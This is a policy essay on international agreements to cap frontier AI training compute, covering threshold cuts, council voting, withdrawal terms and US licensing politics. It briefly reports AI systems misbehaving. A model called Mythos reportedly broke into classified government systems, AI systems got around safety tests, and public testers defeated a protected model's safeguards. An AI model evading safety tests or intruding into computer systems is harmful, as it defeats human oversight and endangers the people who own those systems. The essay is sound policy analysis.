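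Who bears the burden of proof could matter more than which institution decides. Today's tests can rarely prove that an AI system is dangerous or that it is safe, so a body would rarely be able to pause anything if it had to prove danger, and would rarely grant permission if developers had to prove safety.

Researchers also disagree about how much training compute should trigger oversight. Among the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, Miotti and Wasil set the lowest main threshold, at 10²¹ FLOP, and the campaign group PauseAI set the highest, at 10²⁵. Trager and others chose 10²⁴. Some proposals add a second, higher threshold, above which only a joint international laboratory could train models. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since revoked, required reports only above 10²⁶. The specialists' proposals differ by a factor of 10,000, which supports the objection that choosing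 a threshold is partly a policy decision.

### How the restrictions would end

The two full drafts have no end date. Members would review them every three years, but neither text sets conditions for relaxing the limits. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions, including a multi-year record of solving problems in making AI do what people intend, and agreement among experts that the methods work.

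Both drafts let a state leave with 12 months' notice if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. Arms control treaties often use this wording, and in practice the departing state decides whether the events were extraordinary. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty this way in 2002. Under the AI drafts, however, the departing state must destroy its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or hand them over during the 12 months. After it has left, other states may still use force against any project to build superintelligence.

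That condition would prevent a state from using the notice period to prepare a large training run, if someone could enforce it. Scher and colleagues note that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's clusters, but leave them out of the draft.

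Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines how such limits should end. None of the earlier weapons and environmental treaties he reviewed set conditions for ending the whole treaty because it had achieved its purpose. They mostly dealt with members that wanted to leave early.

He then compared several ways to decide when to relax a computing limit. He cared most about whether a condition tracked the real level of risk, and then about how much sovereignty it left to states, how easily they could verify it, and whether earlier treaties had used anything like it. A fixed date is easy to verify but isn't tied to the risk, and developers could spend the last months preparing to race. A period without AI accidents is weak evidence of safety, because the restrictions may have prevented accidents, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could stage one.

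Finke rated progress in safety research and preparedness as the most accurate condition for relaxing a treaty's limits, but such progress is hard to define. In one study he cites, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have relaxed its limits too soon.

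Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice. The limits would apply immediately for five years, while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing them. The member states would have to agree to those conditions, and if they could not, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. This would give a lot of power to any member that wants the limits to lapse, since it would only have to keep disagreeing. Finke suggests that the consent of a smaller group of members could be enough, which would solve that problem but bind the others to conditions they had rejected.

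He also recommends only four months' notice for withdrawal, a third of what the full drafts require, in case a country outside the treaty acquires enough chips to catch up with the members. The fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months, so members should be able to leave in that time and stay ahead. If no outside country had a realistic chance of catching up, he would not include a right to withdraw.

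Scher and colleagues worry more about states that leave than states that never joined. Which danger is greater depends largely on whether the chip controls work. If they do, outsiders cannot get the chips and members have little need to leave quickly. If they don't, a short notice period makes more sense, but the other members would also struggle to make a departing state give up its chips.

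## Testing an AI licensing body against the record

Changing the training threshold looks like the most technical power in the draft treaties, because the council only replaces one number with another. If states would fight over that, they would also fight over the power to ban research or order inspections. Suppose the technical staff propose a tenfold cut. The ban on training would start at 10²³ FLOP instead of 10²⁴, and the requirement for developers to get approval would start at 10²¹ instead of 10²².

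### Outvoting the United States and China

*Article III*, from If Anyone Builds It, sets up the fifteen-seat council of the ISIA treaty. Ten members make a quorum, and a majority of those present and voting decides. If only ten attend and all vote, six votes can confirm the cut even if the United States and China vote against it. Abstentions would normally lower the number further, because a member that abstains does not count as voting. If all fifteen vote, the cut needs eight votes, which the ten elected members could supply without any permanent member of the Security Council.

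The two powers could not easily prevent the vote by staying away. Breaking the quorum takes six absences, so they would need four other members to join the boycott. By then the cut might already have been in force for 30 days under the director-general's emergency power.

Either government on the two-state council can block the cut by objecting. If the cut is blocked, the treaty becomes less strict over time because training keeps getting more efficient. At the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues cite, developers could do about ten times as much with 10²⁴ FLOP after a little over two years. A tenfold cut at that point would only restore the original strictness, so a government that vetoed it would in effect be loosening the treaty.

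If the fifteen-seat council outvoted the United States or China, that country could easily refuse to comply, because it has the data centres and the council can only pass a resolution. It could also stop paying its contributions and, as a last step, withdraw. The two countries would probably be the largest contributors, since the treaty funds the agency on a scale derived from the UN's. Romania, outvoted on the Danube, had to wait until 1938 for European politics to turn in its favour, but the United States and China would not have to wait for a similar change.

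The two-state council would give other countries reason to resist. Formal objections would achieve little because the council need not act on them, so a country that disliked the cut could instead refuse to join, or could look for chips outside the system. The United States and China would have less reason to leave, but each could delay a cut to win an unrelated concession, such as looser export controls.

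If the United States or China refused, the treaty would probably end, while most other refusals would leave gaps that chip controls could partly close. This favours the veto if drafters care mainly about preserving the treaty.

### Who a tenfold cut would cover

The table uses an assumed rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for an Nvidia H100 training a model. Sixteen H100s, roughly the most that an owner may keep undeclared, would do 6.4 × 10¹⁵ a second. The last column uses a rental price of $2 an hour per chip, a round figure for illustration.

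| Training run | Time on 16 H100s | H100s needed to finish in 30 days | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOP | 2 days | 1 | $1,400 |
| 10²² FLOP | 18 days | 10 | $14,000 |
| 10²³ FLOP | 6 months | 96 | $140,000 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 years | 965 | $1.4 million |

These times depend on the assumed speed. An H100 can run about two and a half times as fast with less precise arithmetic, which would shorten every time in the table by the same factor.

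The largest developers would hardly notice the cut, because the treaty already bans their biggest training runs. It would affect developers who can use between about 100 and 1,000 chips for a month, such as a start-up, a university consortium or a public institute building a model for its own language. Training runs of that size, which previously needed approval, would be banned. A doctoral student using one chip for a month would need approval for the first time.

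The cut would also force the council to lower the limit for undeclared clusters from sixteen chips to one or two. Sixteen undeclared chips need five years to complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, which leaves inspectors plenty of time to find them, but only six months to complete one of 10²³. The lower limit would restore the five-year margin, but inspectors would then have to deal with ordinary laboratories and small firms, which are also the sites that governments are least likely to find.

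The staff could fairly answer that if training has become ten times more efficient, a developer with 100 chips is now as dangerous as one with 1,000 used to be. That is a good technical reason to propose the cut. But somebody must still decide whether the extra safety is worth stopping the start-up and the institute, and their governments may have no vote on the two-state council.

### Who would have to adopt it in the United States

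The cut would not bind American developers until an American authority adopted it. After the methyl bromide ruling, a court would most likely treat the council's vote as a promise between governments. Congress would need to pass a statute requiring licences and naming an agency to issue them, most plausibly the Commerce Department, which controls chip exports. The agency would then turn the council's number into a rule.

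On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that the order imposes no duties on companies and that only Congress can change the legal definition of AI. The order also asked for a draft of a new definition within 60 days. If Congress adopts a new definition, that could change which systems a law on AI covers before any international council has voted.

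Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. It cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. But even if every Democratic senator supported licensing, a treaty would need 11 Republican votes, and an ordinary statute would need four to overcome a filibuster, and then the President's signature. Overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

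A refused developer's options for appeal would depend on the statute. Under ordinary administrative law, a federal court checks whether the agency followed the law and had evidence for its decision. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, however, exempts most decisions under it from the general law on judicial review, so a firm can usually appeal inside the Commerce Department but has little chance in court unless it raises a constitutional claim.

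### Controls that already resemble a licence

The difference matters because the first time the government stopped a leading AI model, it used export controls. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but withheld it from general release because of its hacking ability. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, writes in Persuasion that the head of the National Security Agency confirmed that Mythos had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours.

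On 2 June Trump signed an order that set up a framework for testing such models. Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the framework as voluntary. According to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, the order asks companies to show the government powerful new models before releasing them. The order states that it does not authorise any licensing requirement.

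Ten days later the Commerce Department put export controls on Mythos and its scaled-back public version, Fable. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic disabled both. On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. In July the press reported that the administration had approved a wider launch.

Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licence, though no single step was one. The Center, a left-leaning think tank, objects mostly to the procedure, because Congress never clearly authorised the system and the government finalised the framework in August without publishing it. The Center also fears that a president could delay one firm's model while letting a favoured rival launch. It concedes that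 the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and it wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions with mandatory disclosure and court review.

In October, when the framework was still secret, the same critic, Adam Conner, published *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026). He asks which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. An international inspectorate would need an answer to the last question before it could examine an American model.

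The government can cite the text of the order, which disclaims licensing and lets companies choose whether to participate. It can also cite the emergency, since Congress could not have passed a statute in the ten days between the order and the controls. More broadly, Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech* reports Trump's argument that the United States must keep its lead over China and can monitor the technology through the Justice Department if necessary. It also reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio wants to retain the ability to intervene.

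The controls on Mythos and Fable look like a revoked licence, since the government forced a product off the market until its maker met official terms. GPT-5.6 is a weaker example because OpenAI agreed to a request that the order did not oblige it to accept. But the government had shut down a competitor's models two weeks earlier, and few firms would have wanted to risk refusing. The government is right that the order itself created no licence, but its critics are right about how the system worked that summer, although two cases are little evidence for calling it a regime.

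Washington has since secured more promises, but none sets a limit on training. Six companies signed a voluntary accord in September, and on 3 December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year. They also aim to have a committee of each company's board review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

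If the United States used export controls to adopt a lower threshold, American developers would have less protection than farmers had over methyl bromide, where the EPA made a public rule that a court could review. Other governments would also find it hard to check whether an unpublished framework applied the council's threshold.

### What governments have said they want

The clearest call for a new body is the Finnish president's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed on 21 September. Some reports give the number of countries as 22, probably because 22 people signed. The signatories include Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

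The statement asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain levels of ability. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* notes that the text is not binding and specifies no thresholds. The statement also does not mention licensing, binding votes or findings of violation. So even the governments most in favor of a new body have not asked for it to have the power to change a limit over a member's objection.

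*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, India, Britain, France and Japan did not sign. Russia is not on the list either. At publication, therefore, none of the five states with guaranteed seats on the ISIA council had endorsed even exploring an institution. However, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global agreement on AI when his country chairs the G20.

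The two organisers have left the form open. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, personally prefers something like the International Atomic Energy Agency within the UN, but does not want anyone to reject the idea just because of the UN label. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, would like the G7 and G20 to take it up, as DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* reports.

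Trump answered at the UN the next day that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’*. Yet Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Trump's government agreed that same week to hold regular talks with China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries should use the talks to share good practice in testing models, keep human judgment in control and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

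On 19 November Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that neither government put this in a written statement. It also quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". But *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him after the same summit as saying that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes".

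The two remarks are consistent if Trump objects to an authority above the United States but not to a bargain with China. If so, the two-state council is much closer to his position than the fifteen-seat one, though he has not offered to let anyone limit American training runs.

China's public position is friendlier in tone but just as vague about what powers an international body should have. In July Xi said that no single country should dominate AI and called for cooperation. In Shenzhen he told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency, as cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*. Neither remark shows whether China would accept an international council's refusal to grant a licence, though it has favoured a fixed list of duties in the past.

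### How freely a council should move the number

Rapid technical change is the best argument for wide discretion, since a council that needs a new treaty each time it lowers the threshold will always be late. Miotti warns that better algorithms and more efficient chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years. But the threshold would then be useless too, however freely the council could move it. His argument supports acting early more than giving a council broad powers for decades.

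Because there are few chip suppliers, the council could enforce a cut at a small number of factories and ports. Miotti also cites researchers who used free satellite images to follow the construction of a large data centre in the United Arab Emirates. However, a tenfold cut would extend the rules to clusters that fit in an ordinary office building.

The United States also controls much of the supply chain and uses it against China. On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including those Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports Bessent's view that China is buying few of the chips it is still allowed to buy because it is trying to build its own, and that it is probably many years behind. China would have reason to see chip controls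 as enforcement by its main rival, and it will depend less on foreign chips if its own improve.

AI's military value is a strong reason to expect resistance. Trump told reporters after Shenzhen that "whoever wins SI wins", and Bessent separated the understanding on military decisions from the race, in which he said the United States must stay ahead. A government that thinks this way will judge a threshold cut by how it affects that government's lead, much as the Soviet Union judged the Baruch Plan.

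Secrecy makes it harder to justify a cut in the threshold, even to willing members. A test showing that a model below the threshold can do something dangerous would be good evidence for a cut. But if the dangerous act is breaking into classified American systems, the United States will not describe it to a council that includes Russia and China. The director-general would have to ask members to trust evidence they could not see, or wait for evidence everyone could see, which might mean waiting for an attack.

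The United States and perhaps China could also leave and carry on alone, but most other members could not get enough chips to do so. Wide discretion would therefore constrain weak states more than strong ones, even if they were equal under the treaty.

Somebody must still be able to change the number quickly as the technology changes, but these objections suggest that the treaty should limit how far it can move. A state is more likely to tolerate losing a vote if it knew the worst possible result when it joined.

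### A narrower design

Suppose the treaty started from the same limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, but the council could only set it between 10²³ and 10²⁵ and could not cut it more than threefold in a year. Each cut would expire after two years unless the members renewed it. National agencies would issue the licences, and an outside panel would review how the council and the agencies used their powers.

| | Fifteen-seat council | Two-state council | Narrower design |
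|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on a single cut | None | None | Threefold a year, within a fixed range |
| How long a cut lasts | Until the council changes it | Until the council changes it | Two years, unless renewed |
| Who licenses an American developer | The agency | An American and a Chinese inspector | A US agency |
| Where a refused developer can appeal | No court | No court | A US court |

A threefold cut would newly ban runs that need between about 320 and 965 chips for a month, so most of the developers whom a tenfold cut would stop could continue with a licence. A threefold cut also roughly matches a year's gain in efficiency. After two of these cuts, the limit would be just above the bottom of the range, and governments would have to ratify a new range to cut further. Legislators would then decide every few years whether to allow more cuts, without having to approve each one.

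The cap would make the council too slow to respond to a sudden breakthrough. It would need two annual steps to catch up with another sevenfold jump like the one from the transformer. The treaty could allow one emergency cut to any point in the range for 30 days, with no repeat unless the council approves. That would cover a sevenfold jump but not a fiftyfold one. Governments would have to meet to deal with jumps too large for the emergency cut, as the September statement envisages.

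Expiry also loosens controls more than it appears to. If a threefold cut lapsed after two years, the nominal limit would triple, but training would also have become about nine times more efficient. Developers could then do about 27 times as much effective training as on the day of the cut. Renewal should therefore be easy, and members should vote on it well before the deadline.

Drafters could reverse the default, so that the limit fell each year unless the council voted to stop it. A veto could then no longer block a cut, just as no veto could stop UN sanctions from returning to Iran. But governments would have to promise cuts before anyone knew whether efficiency would keep rising at that rate, and a state with a technical lead would have even more reason to stay out.

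National licensing has more political support than an international licence. On 9 November six governments signed the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), along with companies including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The governments included France, which had not signed the September statement. The declaration puts national authorities in charge of oversight and adds independent third-party evaluation. Some campaigners for strict control also want governments to start with national licensing. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, calls on every country to license AI systems before development and again before release, and to exclude companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements.

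Under national licensing, a regulator may be too lenient with its own country's firms, and American practice in the summer of 2026 shows that it may also act in secret. Each agency should therefore have to publish its rules and give the outside panel its reasons for individual decisions, in confidence where necessary. The panel could check whether the council had stayed within its range and whether an agency had applied its own test. It should not judge whether the threshold was wise, because states would then soon treat it as they treated the WTO's Appellate Body.

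An even more modest option would drop licensing and make a few duties binding. *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*, an opinion article in The Indian Express, proposes independent testing above a computing threshold, advance notice of large training runs and a deadline for reporting serious incidents. Developers would also have to show that they can suspend a dangerous system. These duties overlap with what the United States and China are already discussing, so they are probably the easiest place to start. The article warns against stopping there. UN experts first met on cyber security in 2004 and agreed on 11 norms of state behaviour in 2015, but the norms are still voluntary.

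The narrower design would remove several of the legal objections in the United States. Congress could write the permitted range into the statute, so its members would know the lowest threshold they were accepting, and a developer refused a license could sue an American agency. The design would still face Trump's objection to international control, and it would require the licensing system that his June order disclaims. The September statement was partly a response to AI systems that had got around safety tests and broken into real computer systems. A training threshold, wherever the council set it, would not by itself stop a finished model from doing that again.
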